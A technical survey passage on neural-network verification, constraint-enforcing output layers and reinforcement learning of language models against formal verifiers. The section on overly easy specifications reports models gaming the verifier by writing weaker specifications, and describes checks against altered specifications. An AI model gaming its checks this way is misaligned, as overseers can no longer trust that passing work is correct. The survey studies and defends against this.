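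A 2019 method by Zhu and colleagues extracts a verifiable program from a trained network and refines it whenever verification finds a counterexample, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Anderson and colleagues note that this provides a shield only after training, so it cannot protect exploration during training. Manganaris and colleagues find that researchers have tried program-like policies only in fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, two-dimensional car and quadrotor control, and simulated walking robots.

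### Building the rule into the output

If the requirement concerns only the network's output, the system needs no fallback policy or model of the environment. For the car in the cross-wind, the controller had to obey |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25. If the current reading x is 1 and the previous reading y is 0.5, the output must lie between −2.75 and −0.25. A final layer could clip the network's output to just inside this range, so that an output of 0.4 would become slightly less than −0.25. The rule would then hold from the first training step, whatever the weights. Clipping works here because Daggitt and colleagues had already reduced the requirement about the road to a rule about a single output.

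Classifiers need a different kind of correction, because their rules concern which labels may occur together. Chiatti and colleagues call layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability "shield layers", and place this approach between rules used as losses and networks verified by design. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that changes the probabilities so that the most likely value is always permitted.

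Take a network that names the colour of a shape. It gives yellow a probability of 0.3, red 0.5 and blue 0.2, but a rule requires the answer to be yellow. CASPER first picks the permitted value with the highest probability, which here can only be yellow. It then finds the other values that are at least as likely as yellow, apart from a small margin ε. With ε = 0.01, this is only red. Finally, it shares out the combined probability almost equally:

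yellow = (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405, and red = 0.405 − 0.01 = 0.395.

Blue keeps its 0.2. The three values still add up to 1, and yellow is now the most likely.

CASPER uses a shortcut to find the closest probabilities that satisfy the rule, and it sometimes changes them more than necessary. If the network gives yellow 0.2, red 0.55 and blue 0.25, the closest solution (ignoring ε) sets yellow and red to 0.375 and leaves blue at 0.25. CASPER sets all three to about 0.33. Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut never changes which value the layer selects. One round of training on sums of 256 handwritten digits took 62 seconds with the shortcut, compared with 815 seconds with a general optimisation solver.

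Rules that link several labels need some preparation before training. Suppose that yellow shapes must be small and squares must be big. CASPER assigns the labels in a fixed order, say colour, shape and size. If it assigned yellow and then square, no size would satisfy both rules. It therefore combines the two rules into a third, that a yellow shape cannot be a square. Then every choice the rules allow leaves at least one option for the labels that follow. Preparation time can grow exponentially with the number of labels the rules link, but each later prediction is quick.

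The fixed order can lead to poor choices. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.51 to yellow and 0.49 to red, 0.9 to square and 0.1 to circle, and equal probabilities to both sizes. CASPER keeps yellow, which rules out square, so it outputs "small yellow circle". A big red square also obeys the rules, and the network's probabilities make it almost nine times as likely.

### How the other layers differ

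*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Semantic Probabilistic Layer (SPL), which handles all the labels together. It multiplies the probability of each combination of labels by 1 if the combination obeys the rule and by 0 if not, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier dice example, where exactly one of the faces 1 and 6 must show, "only 1" has a probability of 0.54 and "only 6" has 0.04. Dividing by their total, 0.58, gives 0.93 and 0.07. SPL therefore gives forbidden combinations zero probability, whereas semantic loss only penalises the network for giving them any.

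CCN+, from 2024, adjusts each label's score to fit within an interval that the rules allow. If every cat is an animal and the network gives "cat" 0.8 and "animal" 0.3, the score for "animal" has to rise to at least 0.8.

Two further layers handle numerical outputs. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) introduced the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) for programs that generate artificial tables of data. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer (PAL), which applies SPL's idea to continuous quantities. If a network predicting a pedestrian's future position puts 20% of the probability inside a building, PAL removes that part and scales the remaining 80% up to 100%.

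| Layer | Rules it can express | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SPL | Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over yes/no labels | Translates the rule into a circuit, which can become very large |
| CCN+ | The same | A label with many values needs a separate yes/no label for each |
| CASPER | The same, for labels with any number of values | Preparation grows with the number of labels that the rules tie together |
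| DRL | Linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Preparation can take too long for complicated rules |
| PAL | The same as DRL | One exact integration before training, which becomes harder with more outputs |

Rules that use "or" can define a permitted region with holes or separate parts, such as the walkable areas around several buildings. Layers limited to lists of inequalities that must all hold cannot describe such regions.

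### What the layers do to accuracy

Ahmed and colleagues compared SPL with a plain network and with one trained with semantic loss. The tasks were to find the shortest path in a small grid, to complete a person's ranking of sushi, and to find the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the video game Warcraft II. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that were exactly right, and the second is the percentage that obeyed the rules.

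| Task | Plain network | Semantic loss | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 4 × 4 grid | 5.6 / 7.0 | 28.5 / 75.2 | 37.6 / 100 |
| Sushi ranking | 1.0 / 2.7 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 20.8 / 100 |
| Warcraft, 12 × 12 map | 55.0 / 56.9 | 59.4 / 61.2 | 78.2 / 100 |

SPL did better on every task, but the rule may not account for the whole gain. SPL can also represent how labels depend on one another, whereas semantic loss treats them as independent.

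PAL also performed well on real data. Kurscheidt and colleagues used drone recordings of people and vehicles on the Stanford campus and marked the areas where nobody could go. A network with a standard probability model assigned these areas between 14% and 21% of its probability for future positions. DeepSeaProbLog, an earlier neurosymbolic system, assigned them 36% in one scene and 49% in the other. PAL assigned them none, and it gave higher probability to the positions that people reached. The integration took only 17 seconds for the most complicated version of one map, but these predictions had two coordinates, and exact integration becomes much harder with more.

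The evidence for CCN+ and DRL is less favourable. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) tested both on artificial tasks with randomly generated rules. They varied the number of clauses (short rules of the form "A or B or C") per output. They also tried an exact solver that replaces a forbidden answer with the nearest permitted one. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on yes/no outputs compared with a plain network.

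| Clauses per output | CCN+ | Exact solver | Sequential network, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 |
| 3 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 |
| 4 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 |

CCN+ satisfied every rule but hardly improved accuracy, and its results at 3 and 4 clauses were within or close to the range expected from chance. With 16,000 training examples, it lowered accuracy by 1.31 points, while the solver raised it by 1.70 points. DRL increased the average error on numerical outputs, and its preparation timed out with more than two clauses per output. *Beyond the convexity assumption*, however, reports that adding DRL makes artificial data more useful for training other models.

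Buleshnyi and colleagues think the weakness probably comes from correcting outputs one at a time. That would fit the yellow circle example, where corrections that look sensible for each label give an unlikely answer overall. The solver avoids this by searching for the closest complete answer.

### Can a layer hide a bad network?

A layer guarantees that answers are permitted, but not that they are correct. For instance, a layer can stop a medical system from recommending two drugs that are dangerous together, but the drugs it recommends may still be wrong for the patient. Engineers who see perfect compliance may not notice when the network has learned little.

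Konathala and colleagues show in their Warcraft experiments that this can happen. They trained networks with and without the CASPER layer, then tested the effect of removing it from the first group and adding it to the second. "Best route" is the percentage of maps on which the system found a minimum-weight route, and "valid" is the percentage on which its answer was a connected route to the goal.

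| System | 12 × 12: best route | 12 × 12: valid | 30 × 30: best route | 30 × 30: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 59.7 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Trained with CASPER, layer then removed | 57.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| CASPER added after training | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 | 100 |
| CASPER throughout | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 | 100 |
| CCN+ | 74.2 | 100 | timed out | timed out |

Training with the layer did not teach the network the rule. Once Konathala and colleagues removed CASPER, the network broke the rule about as often as one that had never had it. On the larger map, every route was valid with the layer in place, but only 12.1% were the best available. (SPL timed out on both maps in this comparison, which allowed 5 seconds per training example and described the paths differently from Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.)

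Part of the explanation is that the layer can mask the network's mistakes during training as well. In the colour example, if the network gives yellow 0.3 and red 0.5, the layer changes these to 0.405 and 0.395. If the network gets worse and gives yellow 0.25 and red 0.55, the layer's output is the same. The loss therefore does not change, which gives gradient descent no signal to move probability from red to yellow.

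Konathala and colleagues address this by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the network's output and the layer's. The penalty grows with the size of the layer's correction and restores the missing gradient. It raised the share of best routes by 1.2 points on the smaller map and 1.1 on the larger one, though the gain on the larger map is within the variation between runs. The results with the layer removed come from training that included this penalty, so the penalty evidently did not make the network obey the rule without the layer.

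Revel's network also has no safety guarantee without its shield. A practical safeguard is to measure the network without its layer, or a policy without its shield, and to record how often the correction is needed. The objection is weaker when the layer also improves the answers. On the 12 × 12 map, CASPER raised the share of best routes by 19 percentage points because it replaced broken routes with complete ones that were often right.

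A better network may also leave very little to correct. The sequential network in Buleshnyi and colleagues' comparison predicts each output in turn, taking the earlier ones into account. Without being given the rules, it was more accurate than either correction method and broke the rules in at most 1.12% of cases in the table's three settings. It isn't guaranteed to follow the rules, so Buleshnyi and colleagues propose adding the exact solver to catch the remaining violations.

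## What changes when the learner is a language model and the verifier checks its output?

Output layers and shields control what comes out of a network without proving anything about the network itself. Training a language model with a verifier rests on the same idea. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it may have billions of weights, far more than the controllers and classifiers described so far. Proving how it behaves on every possible prompt is infeasible. But if the model writes a mathematical proof, a program or a logical formula, a verifier can check that particular text. Training then makes accepted texts more likely, although the check proves nothing about the model's weights.

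### From a verdict to new weights

A verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so researchers use reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, and the verdict becomes the reward. Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe as follows. The model writes G different answers to the same problem. The verifier checks each one, and the training program gives answer i a reward rᵢ, for instance 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

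Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

The number Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

Suppose the model writes four proofs of a theorem and the verifier accepts only the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The accepted proof gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each rejected proof gets −0.58.

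To keep the update small, GRPO looks at the ratio ρᵢ between the new and the old probability of each answer. It maximises the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ),

where clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits, say 0.8 and 1.2. Once the accepted proof has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further gains nothing. A separate penalty usually keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

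If all four proofs fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. A group in which all four pass has no effect either. On hard problems, every proof in a group often fails. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will fail every attempt in about 92% of groups of eight.

Partial credit can restore the signal. If four failed proofs score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training moves the model towards the best failure. But only differences within the group matter. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as one success and three failures, although the first answer is hardly better than the rest.

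### Provers trained with Lean

In Lean, a proof usually consists of tactics, short commands that each simplify or split what remains to be proved. Lean turns them into a complete formal proof, which a component called the kernel checks. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached Olympiad level by learning from these checks. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its design.

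AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a search program and does not use GRPO. The network takes the current goals as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. The search program tries the tactics in Lean and explores the most promising branches. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so training favors short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the score, which rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

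Human experts had written far too few formal problems for this kind of training, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a mistranslated problem was a valid exercise. The main training phase ran on many of Google's AI chips and took about 80,000 chip-days in total.

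When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof generates variants of it and trains on them before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, after two to three days on each. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 27.9% of a held-out part of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean, with two chip-minutes per problem, and 56.1% with 500 chip-days.

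Later provers reached much higher scores at a lower cost. AlphaProof runs Lean after every tactic, while many other provers write a whole proof before checking it. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) checks one lemma, or intermediate result, at a time. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) has 119 billion parameters and uses 6 billion at a time. In one part of its training, it submits a proof or disproof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In another, it edits files and runs commands as a programmer would.

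Leanstral solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, 7 more than Seed-Prover 1.5. Mistral AI puts the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover. Leanstral solved many more problems when it could use more tokens. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt, 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million. It solved 87% of a set of graduate-level algebra problems, but only 34% of a PhD-level set.

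By the end of September 2026, five other systems had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems, according to leaderboard data cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026). A perfect score does not show how much training on verdicts contributed to the result, since a general model can also use Lean's feedback while it works on a problem.

### Programs that come with proofs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write preconditions and postconditions for each piece of code, and the verifier breaks this specification into smaller claims called proof obligations. The verifier often needs hints, such as loop invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every pass through a loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model directly on Dafny's feedback, using GRPO with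 eight answers per task. The reward has stages, starting with whether the code compiles. A rising average reward can therefore mean that more programs compile, even if no more of them are correct.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give credit for each obligation that a program meets. They sort the obligations into five categories and compute

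Ω = (weighted sum of the share met in each category) / (sum of the weights).

Suppose a task has two postconditions and two checks that the program stays within the bounds of an array. Postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety checks a weight of 0.5. A program that meets one postcondition and both safety checks gets Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.67. A fully verified program gets Ω = 1 plus a bonus of 2, for a score of 3.

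The bonus changes how training treats near misses. In a group with scores of 3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the advantages are 1.70, −0.29, −0.57 and −0.84. Training therefore makes the attempt that scored 0.8 less likely, whereas it would have made it more likely if every attempt in the group had failed.

During training, the model can run the verifier, read its error messages and revise the program over up to 20 turns. A second model, trained only to write the hints and then frozen, also tries to complete the proof of each submission, and the better of the two results counts.

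On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, this training raised the share of unseen tasks solved by a 35-billion-parameter model from 66.1% to 93.5%. The model had to write both the code and the proof. Without the frozen helper, it reached 88.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, two general models that did not receive this training, solved 92.7% and 97.6% under the same conditions.

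Some of the skill carried over to another language. Ma and colleagues tested the model on Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, which it had not been trained on. The model solved 36.6% of the tasks, up from 17.2%.

Ma and colleagues also tried tasks based on real bug reports for Python projects. The model had to write a small program that captured the required behaviour and prove it with Nagini, a verifier for Python. Success on unseen tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. In a harder version, the model also had to repair the project itself. The proof covers only the small program, so they judged the repair by the project's own tests. The share of repairs that passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the helper, it rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, but the trend over training was indistinguishable from chance.

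### Is partial credit better than pass or fail?

Ma and colleagues trained a second model under the same conditions, with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else. The table gives the percentage of unseen DafnyBench tasks solved. It also includes supervised training, in which the model imitates correct solutions.

| Training | Hints only (code given) | Code and hints |
|---|---|---|
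| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Supervised | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass or fail | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Partial credit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Partial credit made a large difference when the model had to write the code as well, but almost none when it only had to supply the hints. The helper cannot explain the gap, because partial credit reached 88.7% without a helper. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails. This may be right, but the untrained model solved about two thirds of the tasks in both columns, so the explanation works only if failures at writing code are concentrated on problems the model almost never solves. All the trained figures are also somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues picked the best version from each run by its score on the test tasks.

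Kim and Yun found a much smaller benefit in theorem proving, where they used Lean's error reports to score individual tactics. Every tactic in a successful proof gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and those from the error onwards get −0.1, since the later ones build on an invalid step. The training program subtracts the group's average pass rate from each score and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

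These scores still have an effect when every proof in a group fails. All the tactics then become less likely, and the faulty ones are pushed down twice as hard. The next table shows what percentage of problems a 7-billion-parameter prover solved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains school competition problems and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
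| No reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Pass or fail | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

Adding tactic scores to the pass-or-fail reward gained 1.3 points on miniF2F but made no difference on ProofNet. For a second prover, the gains were between 0.4 and 1 point, often no larger than the variation between evaluations. Tactic scores alone did no better than the pass-or-fail reward alone in this comparison, probably because a valid step doesn't necessarily bring the proof closer to completion. Results got worse when Kim and Yun scored the tactics after the first error separately instead of treating them all as wrong.

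These experiments suggest that partial credit is most useful when it measures progress towards the whole specification. Dafny's obligations do this more directly than a list of valid tactics. Neither experiment tested counterexamples as a separate form of feedback. A language model can read a counterexample as text and revise its answer, whereas in the training of small networks counterexamples become new data points.

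### Translating requirements into logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common formal language for requirements. It adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. If q means "an obstacle is detected" and s means "the sensor calibrates", then G(q → F s) means that whenever an obstacle is detected, the sensor must calibrate at that moment or later.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to translate English requirements into LTL. The model reads the requirement and the meaning of each symbol, then writes a stylised sentence such as "always, if q, then eventually, s". Ordinary code converts this sentence into a formula, so mistakes in meaning can arise only in the model's part of the translation. The verifier Spot then checks that at least one sequence of events satisfies the formula and that not every sequence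 does. If a check fails, a repair program attempts small corrections.

After supervised training on about 180,000 examples, Quansah and Bonnah continued with GRPO and the reward

α × (the sentence can be converted) + β × (the formula passes both of Spot's checks) − γ × (number of repairs),

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. They then used Spot to test whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The full system produced an equivalent formula for 27.8% of requirements, compared with 18.2% without the GRPO stage. Quansah and Bonnah describe this as a difference of over 30 relative percentage points. More exactly, removing the GRPO stage lowers the result by 34.5%, and adding it to the supervised system raises the result by 53%.

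This gain is surprising because the reward does not depend on the requirement's meaning. A model that answered "eventually, p" to every request would earn the full reward. Part of the gain comes from producing fewer invalid formulas. Multiplying the success rates of the separate checks gives a pass rate of about 87% with GRPO and 73% without it. If the share of valid formulas with the right meaning had stayed the same, the higher pass rate would have raised equivalence from 18.2% to only about 21.5%. The other 6 points must have come from more accurate translations, and the experiment does not isolate the cause of that improvement.

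Most formulas that pass the checks still have the wrong meaning. In a sample of 100 such errors, the most common fault was a misplaced bracket, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Both formulas are satisfiable and neither is always true, so Spot's checks cannot determine which one matches the requirement. Quansah and Bonnah therefore describe the output as a proposal that people may need to review.

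### Verifiers that leave the weights alone

Many systems that combine a language model with a verifier do not train the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models to suggest loop invariants for C programs. A verifier tests each suggestion, and the results go into the next prompt. The best configuration solved 431 of 499 problems. The weakest model solved 342 with the full procedure and 307 when it could not use invariants the verifier had already proved or the valid parts of its own failed suggestions.

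*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to repair formal models of whole systems. It proved 97.86% of the obligations across 27 systems, which averaged 182 obligations each. In both cases, the feedback lasts only for the current task. The next task starts with the same weights, so the model may repeat its mistakes.

Training and run-time use of the verifier can also overlap. Leanstral and the model of Ma and colleagues receive error messages while they work, and training updates their weights based on the final results. AlphaProof trains on variants of a problem while it is trying to solve that problem.

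*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses verdicts less directly. A language model judges whether plans for robots and vehicles obey a rule, and a model checker provides the correct answers. A small classifier then learns to predict when the language model's judgement is right. The classifier's confidence helps select training examples for the planner. This improved the share of plans that obeyed the rules by up to 15%. The classifier's training labels came from a sound check, but for a new plan it gives only an estimated probability that the judgement is correct.

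### What an accepted output guarantees

As with AlphaProof's proofs, the guarantee covers each accepted output, not the model. If the verifier is sound, an accepted output meets its formal statement even if the model guessed it, and further training cannot invalidate it. Each new program still needs its own check, even if the model solves 93.5% of DafnyBench.

A correct answer can fail the check if the verifier runs out of time, so the time limit affects what the model learns. Kim and Yun got their worst results with a limit of 5 seconds per proof, since even fairly simple proofs often took longer. A limit of 15 seconds worked best overall, sometimes better than 30, perhaps because the shorter limit favoured short proofs.

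### Specifications that are too easy

Passing the verifier means little if the specification is weak. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs and rewarded them for passing the verifier. The pass rate rose, but the specifications got weaker because the models learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove.

For a function that doubles a non-negative number x, "the result is 2x" is a full description. "The result is at least x" is also true and passes the verifier, but a function that triples x would also satisfy it.

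Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The verifier checks that the new specification accepts every input the reference accepts, and that its guarantee about the result implies the reference's guarantee. "At least x" fails the second test because it does not imply "2x". The reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the pass rate. On a test set of programs built from several functions, their largest model produced verified answers for 14.0% of programs, compared with 8.3% after supervised training alone. The comparison can only be as strict as the reference, and another language model wrote the references for the training data.

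If the task supplies the specification, the model should not be able to change it. Ma and colleagues compare the specification in each submitted program with the original and check that the program does not assume what it was supposed to prove. A program that fails either test scores below an incomplete one that passes both. They also fix the list of obligations in advance, so the model cannot earn credit by adding easy ones. At the end of Leanstral's code-editing tasks, a separate check compares the finished proofs with the list of theorems the model was asked to prove.

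These measures catch altered or empty specifications more reliably than ones that are subtly too narrow. Wang and colleagues give an example from an earlier tool's model of an algorithm for finding the smallest value of a function. The model started with the value 3 and never tested any other. A model checker found no violation, because the model could finish only when the smallest value was 3.

Specifications can also be too strict. Mistral AI had Leanstral infer what the code in 57 software projects was meant to do and try to prove that it did so. Leanstral found 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to real bugs, 5 of which nobody had reported on GitHub. One was an overflow at the largest possible input, which ordinary testing would probably have missed.

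## What does repeated verification cost, and how large can the network be?

Lean can often check a finished proof in seconds because the proof lists every step. A trained network has no such proof, so a verifier has to search for one. The search can take many minutes for a single image, which limits how often a training loop can verify its network and how large that network can be.

### Why exact verification is hard

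If the input to every ReLU in a network keeps the same sign across the input region, the network is a linear function plus a constant there, and standard methods for linear inequalities quickly decide whether it meets a linear requirement. An unstable ReLU is one whose input can be negative or positive, and the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately, so k unstable ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ cases. A computer can work through the 1,024 cases from ten unstable ReLUs one by one, but fifty give about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ cases, which would take about 36 years at a million per second.

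The count depends on the input region as well as the network. In the two-pixel classifier, one of the two hidden neurons is unstable at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.05, both neurons have a fixed sign, so only one case remains.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* illustrates why by turning logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. Solving a puzzle means finding true or false values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c".

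Such a network can take each variable as an input between 0 and 1. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable x, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Determining whether all these quantities can be zero at once therefore solves the puzzle.

The theorem describes the worst case over all such networks, so individual checks can still be quick. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as interval bounds.

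### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers avoid listing every case by using branch and bound:

1. Compute guaranteed bounds on the output over the current region.
2. If the bounds prove the requirement, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, test some inputs in the region. If one breaks the requirement, stop and return it as a counterexample.
4. If none does, split the region and repeat the procedure on each part.

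A split can divide the range of an input or fix the sign of an unstable ReLU. Either way, the bounds on each part become tighter.

Verification takes more work when the input range has to be split, as the one-weight network y = ReLU(x + 1) − w·ReLU(x) shows. At w = 1.2, the network meets the requirement that y be at least 0.5 for x between 0 and 1, but interval bounds over the whole range cannot prove it. For x between a and b, the interval lower bound is 1 + a − w·b. The two halves of the range give 0.4 and 0.3, which are too low. The four quarters give 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55, which completes the proof after seven bound computations, counting those for the whole range and the halves.

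A network that barely meets its requirement takes more computation to verify than one that meets it easily. At w = 0.4, a single computation is enough, but at w = 1.49, just inside the limit of 1.5, repeated halving takes 25 computations.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make the search much faster because the parts are independent. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts at once. But Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the number of parts can still grow exponentially.

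### Cheap bounds during training, complete verification at the end

The timings in the certified-training study by Kaulen and colleagues show why complete verification has to be done after training. For their seven-layer networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, complete verification took an average of 47 seconds per test image. One training run goes through 50,000 images 160 times, so it needs 8 million bound computations, which would take about 12 years at 47 seconds each. Interval bounds can be computed quickly enough to use at every gradient step.

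The automated search for good MTL-IBP settings used incomplete verifiers and took 237 hours. Complete verification of ten selected networks then took 1,311 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours. For SABR, the total fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction as more than tenfold, but these figures give factors of 6.3 and 7. The best trade-offs could still be identified with the shorter limit, so the comparison between methods did not change. A longer limit mainly raises the reported certified accuracy slightly, because a few more proofs finish in time. On Tiny ImageNet, preserving the comparison required a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the total time.

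### How large are the networks now?

The 2026 competition tested 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first on the 24 benchmarks of the main track, settling 3,164 of 3,373 checks with a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, a new tool its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Requirement | Checks settled |
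|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel up to all 150,528 values | The label stays the same | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number | 32 of 32 |
| Certified-trained image classifiers | About 17 million or more | 3,072 or 12,288 | The label stays the same at ε from 1/255 to 8/255 | 38 of 60 |
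| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same at ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Quadrotor controller with Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | A Lyapunov condition holds in given rings of states | 80 of 80 |

A network's size alone is clearly a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table passed every check, while many checks on much smaller image classifiers remained undecided. This is partly because of how the organisers and developers chose the checks. Of the 60 checks on the certified-trained classifiers, 36 had already taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or exceeded its 1,000-second limit.

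Most of the tools did poorly on the smallest network, the one for the quadrotor. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its requirements, and no other tool settled more than 9 of its 80 checks. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, far more than any other tool, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them.

Verifying the aircraft networks has become faster. In 2017, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

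### Faster abstract interpretation

Training and branch and bound both compute bounds repeatedly, so computing them faster helps both. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scepter, which speeds up existing methods and, in exact arithmetic, leaves their bounds unchanged.

DeepPoly, one of these methods and a close relative of CROWN, stores large tables of coefficients that relate the neurons of one layer to those of another. Most of the entries are zero, and which ones are zero depends on how the layers are connected, not on the weights. Earlier software works out the positions of the zeros again in every analysis, often while the GPU sits idle. Scepter works them out once for each network design and generates a program that only does the arithmetic.

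On a GPU, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, averaged over the networks that both completed. It was 14.8 times as fast for interval bounds and 11 times as fast for CROWN-IBP. These averages depend heavily on small networks, which made up 28 of the 44 tested. For DeepPoly, Scepter was 8.5 times as fast on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons but only about twice as fast on those with 100,000 to a million. For interval bounds on VGG-16, it was 1.2 times as fast.

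Scepter also completed DeepPoly on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons, and on ResNet50, which has 2.9 million. The largest network that earlier DeepPoly software completed in these tests had about 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on VGG-16 in the same comparison, although it settled all 18 VGG-16 checks in the competition. The comparison and the competition used different hardware and input regions. Singh and colleagues perturbed whole images, whereas some of the competition's checks change a single pixel.

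Computing bounds faster can also allow proofs to finish that would otherwise time out. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure on the 80 quadrotor checks with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA. With Scepter, the procedure settled every check within 19 seconds, at a median rate of 6.27 million parts per second. With auto_LiRPA, it settled only 12 within 25 seconds.

### When the weights change

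In a training loop, the previous proof no longer applies after each weight update. Incremental verification is designed to reuse some of the earlier work instead of starting again.

The simplest case is a proof that guarantees more than is required. At w = 1.2, the proof over the four quarters guarantees that the one-weight network's output is at least 0.55. Because x is at most 1, raising w lowers the output by no more than the increase in w, so the old proof still works up to w = 1.25. In a deep network, a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, so the old proof may cover only weight changes much smaller than a normal training step.

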